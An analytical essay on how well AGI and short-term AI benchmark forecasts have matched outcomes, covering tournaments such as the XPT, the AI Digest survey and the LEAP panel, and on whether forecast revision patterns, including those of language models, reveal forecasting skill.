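According to the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. He based this on an estimate of when computers would match the processing power of the human brain, and his forecast has stayed close to 2028 ever since.

If Legg had assumed in 2000 that the chance of AGI was the same every year, a median of 2028 would have meant about a 2.4% chance each year. By 2018, the same median would have meant 6.7%, so Legg would have needed regular evidence that AGI was closer than previously expected to keep the median at 2028.

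Legg didn't need such news if the original forecast already concentrated the chance of AGI in the late 2020s. A forecast based on growing computing power naturally has that shape, and the date doesn't need to change as long as computing power grows as expected. Legg may therefore have had few real surprises, whereas Lifland revised often because progress kept departing from expectations.

Legg could also have anchored on an early guess and been lucky that the world moved towards it. Others used the same method less successfully. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Many people made predictions around 2000, and readers today remember the ones that still look plausible. To tell whether Legg was insightful or lucky, we would need to know what would have changed his mind, such as a decade in which computing power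 grew quickly but AI did not improve.

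## Short-term AI forecasts compared with outcomes

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists unpredictability among the factors that make AI more dangerous, because new abilities often emerge faster than experts expect. Forecasts made a year or a few years ahead can be used to check this claim, since many of them now have outcomes.

A single forecast that proves too low is little evidence that forecasters update too slowly. If forecasters learn from their errors, the direction of one error shouldn't predict the direction of the next. About half of the outcomes in each round should land above the median forecast, even if nearly all of them did in the previous round. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that forecasters update too little.

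The ideal version of this test would follow the same people from round to round and tell them how they had done. None of the main sets of AI forecasts comes close to that:

| Forecasts made | Forecasters | Overlap with earlier rounds | Earlier results they could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2021 | Paid forecasters on the site Hypermind | None | None |
| July–August 2022 | Hypermind, Metaculus and Jacob Steinhardt | Same site, but perhaps different people | Those of the 2021 round |
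| June–October 2022 | 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) | At least one person from Hypermind | Those of the 2021 round, from July |
| November 2024–January 2025 | 421 people in the AI Digest survey | Unknown | Those of the 2021 and 2022 rounds |
| August 2025–May 2026 | The LEAP panel | Same panel throughout, but mostly new questions | Those of the XPT, from September 2025 |

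### The surprise of 2022

In August 2021, Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Each question carried a $5,000 prize pool. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, gives the first results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
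| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, up to professional level) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may have made them look more confident than they were. But Eli Lifland, who took part, thought the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a forecast without this limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance of a MATH score above 50.3% by 2026.

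Unlucky timing made the MATH miss look worse. The 50.3% result, from Google's Minerva model, came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the 2021 forecasters would have seemed far more accurate, even though AI would have been just as good at mathematics.

The second round is better evidence of whether forecasters learn, because they could see how badly the first had gone. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%. Steinhardt had registered his own forecasts in July 2022, and the outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were about right on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution.

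Hypermind's MMLU forecast looks like underreaction even without hindsight. In July 2022, the median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining two already published methods should give about 74.2%, so the median was below what existing methods should already have been able to reach. The question stayed open for another month after that. One reader wondered whether old forecasts that nobody had updated were holding the median down, in which case the underreaction was partly due to neglect.

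The data from the two rounds are too thin to support Sarma and colleagues' conclusion that machine learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Steinhardt's impression that researchers had done badly in the first year came mostly from informal conversations, and the second-year researchers were Steinhardt himself and the AI experts in the XPT. He thought they did better partly because people who register forecasts are more likely to be right, and partly because a formal forecast takes more effort than a casual remark.

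### Four outcomes in the persuasion tournament

The XPT overlapped with Minerva's release. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. AI had just reached 50%, so many of them probably hadn't heard about that result when they made such a low forecast. They later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited Steinhardt's first results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

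By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that the two groups had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
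| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How strongly these figures count against the forecasters depends on how closely the four outcomes are linked. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'. But all four depend on better language models. If they were so closely linked that the least likely one guaranteed the rest, the chances would be 2.3% and 8.6%. The actual chances implied by each group's forecasts are somewhere between these extremes. So the experts may have been fairly unlucky, but it is hard to attribute the superforecasters' errors entirely to bad luck.

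The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. So these forecasters weren't sceptical about new technology in general. Perhaps they treated AI and clean energy as more similar than they were.

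### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends, recruited its 421 forecasters mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. The last column shows the rise they expected as a percentage of the rise that occurred, so a figure below 100% means they underestimated the rise.

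| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
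| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | about 890% |

These forecasters did much better on benchmarks than those of 2021 and 2022, and their stated uncertainty there was about right too. Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 81% of those ranges did so across the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue.

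The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to Epoch AI, all three happened. If the three were independent, the forecasts would imply about a 12% chance of this, so the outcome isn't strong evidence of bias. The result for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also required a judgment call, because OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) initially said in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they wouldn't be able to resolve the question.

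OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was under way. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the respondents on the final leaderboard made their forecasts before the announcement and the other 275 made theirs after it. The best reported FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 24%, which was higher than the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025. That median proved about 30 points too low, and the later group's about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% was so accurate partly because these errors offset each other.

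Epoch AI calls the second error a slight overreaction. But the two groups were different people, so it isn't strictly a revision. The later group may also have started from a figure that was too high. OpenAI's 24% came from its own tests, while the highest score Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7%, and Epoch AI's measurements decided the outcome. Someone who expected a rise of 26 points would have forecast 50% from OpenAI's figure and about 45% from Epoch AI's, so the high starting figure could explain half of the overshoot.

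### LEAP forecasts and the events of 2026

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the LEAP panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a competitive programming benchmark. The best model had recently scored 0% on these problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites this as a sign that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

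The miss is less dramatic than "five years of progress in a few weeks" suggests. A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best four models before it had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time. New problem sets keep appearing, and a high score on any of them counts. With four such sets, the chance of at least one score that high is nearly 20%. Forecasters should have allowed for this, because the question was about the best score and not a typical one, but their mistake may have been partly about how benchmarks work.

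In spring 2026, the panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours. The Mythos result of 8 May was 3 hours and 6 minutes, nearly reaching both forecasts before the survey closed.

The experts' median will be right only if the horizon grows by just another 10% or so in more than seven months. That is very unlikely, especially given the acceleration at Anthropic that METR reported in November.

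The panel's forecast about mathematics is the hardest to score. In August and September 2025, panellists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the remaining six, came in November 2026.

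That doesn't settle the question, because the Clay Institute must accept the solution. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication, so the proof can't count by the end of 2027. It can count by the end of 2030 if the institute acts quickly, but the institute took seven years to accept the one earlier solution.

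The 10% forecast for 2027 will probably prove too high, even though AI progressed faster than the panel expected. Dan Mayland, interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, had read the rules and gave 2% for 2027, because under them someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. For 2030 he gave 40%, twice the panel's median.

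If a proof was equally likely to appear at any time, the panel's forecasts imply roughly a 5–7% chance of one by November 2026. The lower figure comes from the panel's 10% forecast for the end of 2027 and assumes that panellists ignored the two-year wait. The higher figure assumes that they allowed for the wait, so that their 20% forecast for the end of 2030 covers only proofs published by the end of 2028. Most panellists should have been quite surprised in both cases, though events this unlikely do happen.

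### Starting figures and neglected trends

Forecasters who stay too close to a starting figure will underestimate change when progress is fast. Several of the written explanations suggest that some forecasters did this.

In the AI Digest survey, four starting figures are known to have been misleading, and each time the forecasts missed in the direction that the bad figure would have pushed them:

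| Question | Figure given or reported | Better figure | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 45% | Too low |
| Revenue | $4.7bn | about $6.4bn | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, after o3 | 71.7% | about 62% | Too high |
| FrontierMath, after o3 | 24% | 18.7% | Too high |

The organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured a score of 45% on Cybench. o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified was the best of five attempts, and Binksmith and colleagues didn't accept it as a valid score. Some respondents still started their forecasts from the older score of 55%, though.

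Forecasters who added a reasonable amount of progress to each of these figures would have produced the same pattern. The errors in the figures are too small to explain the largest misses. Respondents expected Cybench scores to rise by 27 points. Had they started from 45%, they would have forecast 72%, still 10 points too low.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, based a revenue forecast on the figure given on the form. In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra recalled multiplying that figure by a plausible growth rate, as many other respondents did. Cotra had misread the question as being about revenue for the whole of 2025, when it asked for December's revenue multiplied by 12, but the mistake did not matter because the forecast started from the form's figure.

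Respondents could have made a more accurate forecast by extrapolating the revenue figures that AI Digest (2025) gave them as background. OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen from $1.3 billion in October 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, or about 3.4-fold a year. Anthropic's was on course to rise from $100 million in September 2023 to $1 billion at the end of 2024, or about 6.3-fold a year. Extending both trends to December 2025 gives a total of about $25 billion, which is much closer to the actual $30.4 billion than the median forecast of $16 billion was.

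A cautious forecaster had some reason not to assume that revenue would keep growing at its recent pace. Growth normally slows as companies get bigger, and OpenAI's revenue had risen by only $0.2 billion between June and August 2024. Respondents had also seen OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in total revenue for 2025. But a forecast of $16 billion for three companies left little room for the recent pace to continue.

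The LEAP panel also favored a slower, older trend in its time horizon forecast. An increase from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 by December means doubling about every seven months, the historical average. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly three and a half months, for tasks that AI completes half the time. If the 80% horizon grew at that pace, it would reach about eight hours by the end of 2026. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. Ajeya Cotra's January forecast had also relied on the long-run trend.

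Forecasting from long-run trends is often sensible, since a recent acceleration may be noise. In the urn experiments, people overreacted to apparent changes when real ones were rare. But by April 2026 the faster trend had lasted about two years, so it deserved more weight than the median panellist seems to have given it.

Many panellists who doubted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem noted that mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, almost exactly the median expert's forecasts for AI. That may be a coincidence, because some panellists relied on different evidence, such as a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one. Still, the median forecast implied that AI would barely increase the rate of such solutions in the next five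 years.

The way a website displays a question may also affect forecasts. A participant in both Hypermind and the XPT recalled that Hypermind had plotted the current scores next to the question, and guessed that this led less informed forecasters to make lower forecasts. Nobody has tested this by showing different starting figures to randomly chosen groups of AI forecasters, so the evidence for anchoring remains circumstantial.

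### How simple rules would have done

Forecasts that miss can still be useful if they beat a simple rule. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the XPT forecasts with two such rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The evidence that the median beat the no-change rule was weak, and it didn't beat the trend rule.

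Those comparisons cover all 38 questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule does well on such questions but badly on AI benchmarks. In the AI Digest survey, it would have missed by an average of 40 percentage points on the four benchmarks scored in per cent, compared with 10 for the median forecast. But on public concern about AI, it would have missed by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the median forecast.

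Extending a trend is hard for a new benchmark. When Steinhardt's forecasters began, only a couple of results on MATH had been published, all of them very low. One reader suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks usually change after publication. On LAMBADA, an older test of language understanding, scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who knew of a few such cases might still have expected a low score on MATH, while assigning a much higher probability to a big jump.

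### Are the errors really one-sided?

Across Steinhardt's first round, the XPT and the AI Digest survey, AI did better than forecast on 11 of 13 measures of ability. If each measure were an independent coin toss, 11 or more would come out in AI's favour about once in 90 tries. But the results within each round depend on many of the same models. If each round is counted as a single toss instead, all three would come out in AI's favour one time in eight. Even that calculation treats the rounds as more independent than they are, because MATH and MMLU appear in two of them and Minerva's results surprised people in both.

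The errors also got smaller. The forecasts for two of the 11 cases, RE-Bench and FrontierMath, were close to perfect. Forecasters may have learned from earlier misses, or people who already expected rapid progress may have been more likely to answer the AI Digest survey. It is impossible to tell which without earlier forecasts from the same people.

Forecasters have also overestimated how fast things would change. On Metaculus, fewer AI developments had happened by 2021 than users expected, and events in 2025 moved more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. Progress on altered images, the only measure of robustness in Steinhardt's contest, was slower than forecast. The AI Digest respondents expected public concern about AI to more than quadruple, but it rose by less than 50%. Some of them expected fears about jobs and safety to become widespread in 2025. Epoch AI suspects that others picked a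 small round number. People who think about AI every day may also overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

The LEAP results reported so far are especially likely to exaggerate how much forecasters underestimate AI progress. A forecast of the highest score by the end of 2026 can prove too low at any time during the year, but it can't prove too high until the year ends, so an early check can find only underestimates. This problem affects the results for LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon, as well as Cotra's own early reassessment in March. Results that exceed forecasts are also more likely to be written up. Most of LEAP's questions, including those about hiring, data centres and company valuations, have no final outcome yet.

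Cotra's later review is a fairer check, because it covers ten predictions chosen in advance. In January 2026, Cotra named five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored them in August. AI had clearly managed two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving every problem at the 2026 mathematics olympiad. It had arguably managed two more, making a simple visual novel and producing mathematics worthy of a top journal, but it was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

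By mid-August, AI had succeeded at between two and four of the tasks. The January probabilities implied about 3.7 successes by then, if each task was equally likely to be completed at any time during the year. The count therefore doesn't confirm Cotra's impression that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted. Progress was well ahead of schedule in mathematics and roughly on schedule in logistics and video. Cotra warned that the tasks had to be easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. This applies to most short-term AI questions, since forecasters can only score questions that have clear answers.

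Cotra is also one of the few people with scored forecasts for two successive years, and the errors changed direction. Cotra's 2025 forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too low on revenue. The 2026 software forecast was too low. For revenue, Cotra raised the expected growth and forecast $110 billion for December 2026. Cotra described this as about a fivefold increase, matching the previous year, but $110 billion is 3.6 times the earlier $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion.

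The AI Digest ran its survey again in January 2026, with questions about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion that cover the whole year. If enough people took part both times, the organisers could check whether those who underestimated revenue or Cybench scores in 2025 did so again, and whether those who overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores became too cautious.

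## Whether revision patterns identify good forecasters of AI

Accuracy is the best evidence of forecasting skill, but it takes a long time to measure. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post by a Good Judgment Project participant, it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. An AGI forecast answers a single question, which may stay open for decades. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) list five kinds of evidence that can identify skilled forecasters sooner, including behaviour. Revisions are behaviour that anyone can observe straight away, so it would be useful if they showed whom to trust.

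### Small, frequent steps

The most accurate people in the geopolitical tournament revised often and in small steps. An AI forecaster with the same habits may also have started from a sound forecast and followed the news closely. But the revisions can look the same if the first forecast was bad. Suppose two people each raise their probability of AGI by 2035 by one percentage point a month for ten months, and the evidence at the end supports 70%. The person who started at 60% is now at 70%, while the person who started at 20% is at 30%, still 40 points too low.

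Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, asked seven language models 40 questions whose answers the researchers already knew, with four levels of background information ranging from none to a full briefing. They fitted a line to measure how fast each model's probability for the correct answer rose with each level. A model that starts at 90% can gain only 10 points, and they prove that its line can't rise by more than 4 points per level if its forecasts never fall. A model that starts at 50% can reach 20 points per level, so a large response to evidence may only mean that the first forecast was poor.

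After Jenkins and Cardei controlled for the accuracy of the first forecast, the link between early movement towards the truth and final accuracy became about three times as strong. Revisions can therefore provide some evidence of skill among forecasters whose first forecasts were equally accurate. Nobody can make this adjustment for AGI forecasts yet, because nobody knows how accurate the first forecasts were.

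A forecaster can also make small revisions without reading any news. Someone who assumes an event has the same chance of happening each year can use a formula to lower their forecast slightly every month as the deadline approaches.

### Few reversals

A forecaster who rarely reverses may be good at ignoring noise, since people who overreact to rumours have to take back part of each revision. But the number of reversals to expect from a good forecaster depends on the question. If the next revision is always equally likely to be up or down, the chance of making ten revisions without a reversal is only 1 in 512. If the question is whether an event will happen by a deadline, and the risk of it happening is constant over time, 19 downward revisions in a row can be more likely than not.

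A forecast that never changes is even harder to interpret. Shane Legg's date of about 2028 could reflect insight or stubbornness. The statistical tests don't help much. Someone who says 30% every month whatever happens passes the movement test exactly, because their movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero. They also pass the test of whether earlier revisions predict later ones, because all their revisions are zero.

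One way to tell the difference is to ask in advance what would change the forecaster's mind. For example, a forecaster might say that their probability of AGI by 2035 will be 60% if an AI agent successfully runs a small company next year, and 35% if none does. If they think the chance of success is 40%, their probability today should be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 35%, or 45%. If an agent then succeeds and they stay at 45%, they should be able to name other evidence that offset the success.

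### The crowd moving towards one's view

Someone who understands the evidence sooner than the crowd, like Yudkowsky's better Bayesian, will often see the crowd move toward their view. Lewis points out that this also happens to overconfident forecasters.

In his example, the crowd gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and nine of them happen, so the crowd is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster says 99% every time. As evidence comes in, the crowd moves towards that forecaster on nine questions out of ten. The forecaster still gets a worse Brier score, here on the scale from 0 to 2:

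| | Crowd (90%) | Forecaster (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on each of the nine events that happen | 0.020 | 0.0002 |
| Score on the one that doesn't | 1.620 | 1.960 |
| Average | 0.180 | 0.196 |

The large loss on the tenth question outweighs the small gains on the other nine. When only a few questions have resolved, though, the forecaster will probably look very accurate, since there is a 73% chance that the first three events all happen.

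A fairer measure is the average size of the crowd's later moves towards the forecaster, counting moves away as negative. In Lewis's example, the crowd moves 10 points towards the forecaster nine times and 90 points away once, so the average is zero. A forecaster who knew more than the crowd would have a positive average over many questions.

There is only one long series of crowd forecasts for AGI, and which forecasters it seems to favour depends on when someone checks it. The Metaculus median moved from 2030 to 2033 in the year to February 2026, then returned to 2030 by November. The first move seemed to favour people who expected AGI later, and the second those who expected it sooner.

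Researchers have also turned agreement with the crowd into a formal score. Witkowski et al., in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, score forecasts immediately against a stand-in for the outcome, such as a crowd forecast. On data from a geopolitical tournament, this was competitive with scoring against outcomes when there were few questions. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* gives a reason, which is that scoring against the crowd removes some luck. The ideal forecast for an event may be 70%, and a good crowd will be close to that, while the outcome can only be 0% or 100%.

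The method depends on the crowd forecasting well. If the evidence supports 60% and the crowd says 30%, a forecaster who copies the crowd gets a perfect score, while one who says 60% gets a penalty. The method therefore can't show whether people who disagree with the crowd about AI are ahead of it or wrong.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Before any questions had resolved, the organisers could rate participants by how well they predicted one another's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported in 2023 that the participants who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI. That seemed a reason to trust the less worried participants.

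After 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who predict others' views well may simply hold fairly typical views themselves.

So a good short-run record in this tournament is not a reason to prefer either high or low estimates of the danger from AI. Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-run questions. The accuracy scores were based on 38 questions, well short of 100, so they were affected by luck, which tends to hide a real correlation. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI.

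Forecasters with good records probably deserve the most trust on questions like those they have been tested on, such as who will win an election next year. A record on AI questions therefore seems more relevant to forecasting AI than a record on geopolitics. The tournament's AI experts gave higher probabilities than its superforecasters did to the benchmark results that AI later achieved, although those results were closely related to one another.

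More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%. If he does, the outcome will favour the experts' view by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only 99 to 91, which is very little evidence.

### Language models as forecasters

In mid-2026, Scott Alexander judged in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the best AI forecasters and the best human ones were too close to tell apart on short-term questions. He was less sure about long-term and unusual questions. When two AI forecasters gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, he suspected that the question was too unlike those they had been tested on.

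Language models also make revision easier to study, because a researcher can ask a model the same question with and without a piece of news. This is impossible with a person who has already read it. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, did this with a test called EvolveCast. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and treated each new user comment as a sign that something might have happened. They searched the previous week's news for the article that best matched each comment, which gave them 1,613 question-article pairs.

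Yuan and colleagues tested six small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model forecast the event as of the day the question opened, and again as of the day of the article, with the article's headline included. The researchers compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus community prediction.

The models matched the direction of the crowd's change (up, down or none) in only 21–35% of cases, compared with a third for random guessing. When asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model was right 49% of the time. The larger models did worse when they were also given all the earlier news.

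Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond too little to news, but their evidence for this is weak. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, notes that Yuan and colleagues don't directly compare the size of the models' revisions with the size of the crowd's. Their main measure is the squared difference between the two revisions. If the crowd moves 10 points, a model that doesn't move gets the same score as one that moves 20. The models also gave most of their forecasts as whole numbers from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a change of two or three points. A model that sensibly kept the same number after minor news would be counted as missing the crowd's change.

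A more basic problem is that the test uses the crowd as the standard. Suppose an article justifies a rise of 20 points, but the crowd has risen by only 8 so far. A model that raises its forecast by the correct 20 points is 12 points away from the crowd, while one that raises it by 5 is only 3 points away, so the model that underreacted would score better. The crowd may also have moved because of other news, the passage of time or new forecasters joining.

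Yuan and colleagues used the crowd as the benchmark because scoring against the outcome would penalize reasonable uncertainty. That is true for a single question, but luck averages out over many questions. If larger revisions would have improved the models' average score, the models probably underreacted, whatever the crowd did.

Jhang gave models short everyday situations, then added a sentence that people had already labelled as making a conclusion more or less likely, which avoided relying on a crowd. All 15 model setups, including recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. Thirteen of them moved 2 to 9 points less when the sentence began "Someone said that" than when it was presented as something the model had learned. Nobody knows the correct size of these revisions, so Jhang doesn't claim that the models overreact or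 underreact.

Hindsight can also distort such tests. In Jenkins and Cardei's experiment, another language model wrote the background information. When that model didn't have the outcome, the average probability for the correct answer rose from 52% to 57%. When it had the outcome but was told not to reveal it, the probability rose to 69%. A check found explicit hints in under 2% of cases, so the model had probably selected or strengthened evidence for the right answer. Alternatively, it may have produced weaker evidence when it lacked the outcome.

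People who judge old AGI forecasts can easily make the same mistake. If they list in 2026 the warning signs that forecasters ignored in 2021, almost any revision will look too small.

### Scoring forecasters by how predictable their revisions are

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, developed a measure that needs neither outcomes nor a crowd. It takes a forecaster's earlier and later beliefs on many questions and fits a line:

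later belief − earlier belief = a + M × earlier belief + residual

M should be zero under the martingale property. A positive M means that high probabilities tend to rise more than low ones do, as if the forecaster were becoming more convinced of what they already believed.

The study tested six language models on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. On forecasting questions, M averaged 0.037 per step, so a belief at 80% gained about two percentage points more per step than a belief at 30%. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, 12 of the 18 values of M were negative and none was statistically significant.

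In the study by He and colleagues, scores further from zero were associated with worse accuracy on forecasting questions. This is the most direct evidence that a pattern of revisions can identify poor forecasters before outcomes are known. But most of these systems did little better than answering 50% every time, so the result may not help to distinguish good forecasters from very good ones. The study found no such link for decisions about papers, and it examined only how models revised while reasoning, not how the models responded to outside news.

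Applying the score, M, to people would be difficult because random errors in their answers push it down. Suppose a person's real beliefs vary across questions by about 20 percentage points, and each first answer is typically off by 5 points. Even if the person updates perfectly, M will be about −0.06, which is further from zero than the models' average on forecasting questions. A researcher would also need each person's forecasts on many different questions, but AGI forecasters usually publish several forecasts of the same thing.

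*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both this score and Augenblick and Rabin's movement test to AI agents, and considers how noise inflates movement. Researchers can measure the noise in an AI system's answers by asking it the same question repeatedly, which works less well with people because they tend to remember their previous answer.

### What a testable record needs

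A forecaster who wants other people to be able to check their revisions should publish a full probability distribution each time, with its date. In this example, AGI doesn't arrive in 2027:

| AGI by the end of | Forecast at the start of 2027 | Start of 2028, if only time had passed | Forecast at the start of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2029 | 30% | 22% | 35% |
| 2032 | 50% | 44% | 55% |
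| 2046 | 80% | 78% | 80% |

If the forecaster had published only a median, readers would just see it move about a year earlier. The full forecast shows that news or rethinking made the forecaster more confident in a fast route to AGI, raising the chance of AGI by 2029 by 13 points while hardly changing the chance by 2046.

Full distributions also allow better tests. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) shows how to use revisions alone to test whether a series of distributions is calibrated. The test divides the old forecast into, for example, ten periods with a 10% chance each. Later forecasts can give any one period more or less than 10%, but the average for each period should be 10% over many revisions. A steady shift of probability towards the early periods would suggest underreaction, or a run of surprises from the same source.

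The definition of AGI should stay the same throughout. A forecaster who wants to change it can publish forecasts under both definitions on the same day, so readers can see how much of the change in the forecast comes from the wording. It also helps if several forecasters use the same definition, because questions differ greatly in difficulty. In Jenkins and Cardei's main test, the choice of question accounted for about 85% of the variation in final accuracy, and the choice of model for less than 1%.

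Forecasters should also record the dates on which they reconsidered a forecast and left it unchanged. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether an unchanged forecast was reconsidered or neglected.

Forecasters need to write down the reason for each revision when they make it, because new evidence, a corrected mistake, a friend's opinion and the passage of time can all produce the same revision but call for different tests. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) looks for patterns in forecasters' written reasons that go with accuracy, including whether the uncertainty they express matches their numerical forecast. Written reasons also let readers check later revisions. If a forecaster moves their date three years earlier because of one benchmark result that turns out to be a measurement error, they should then move it most of the way back.
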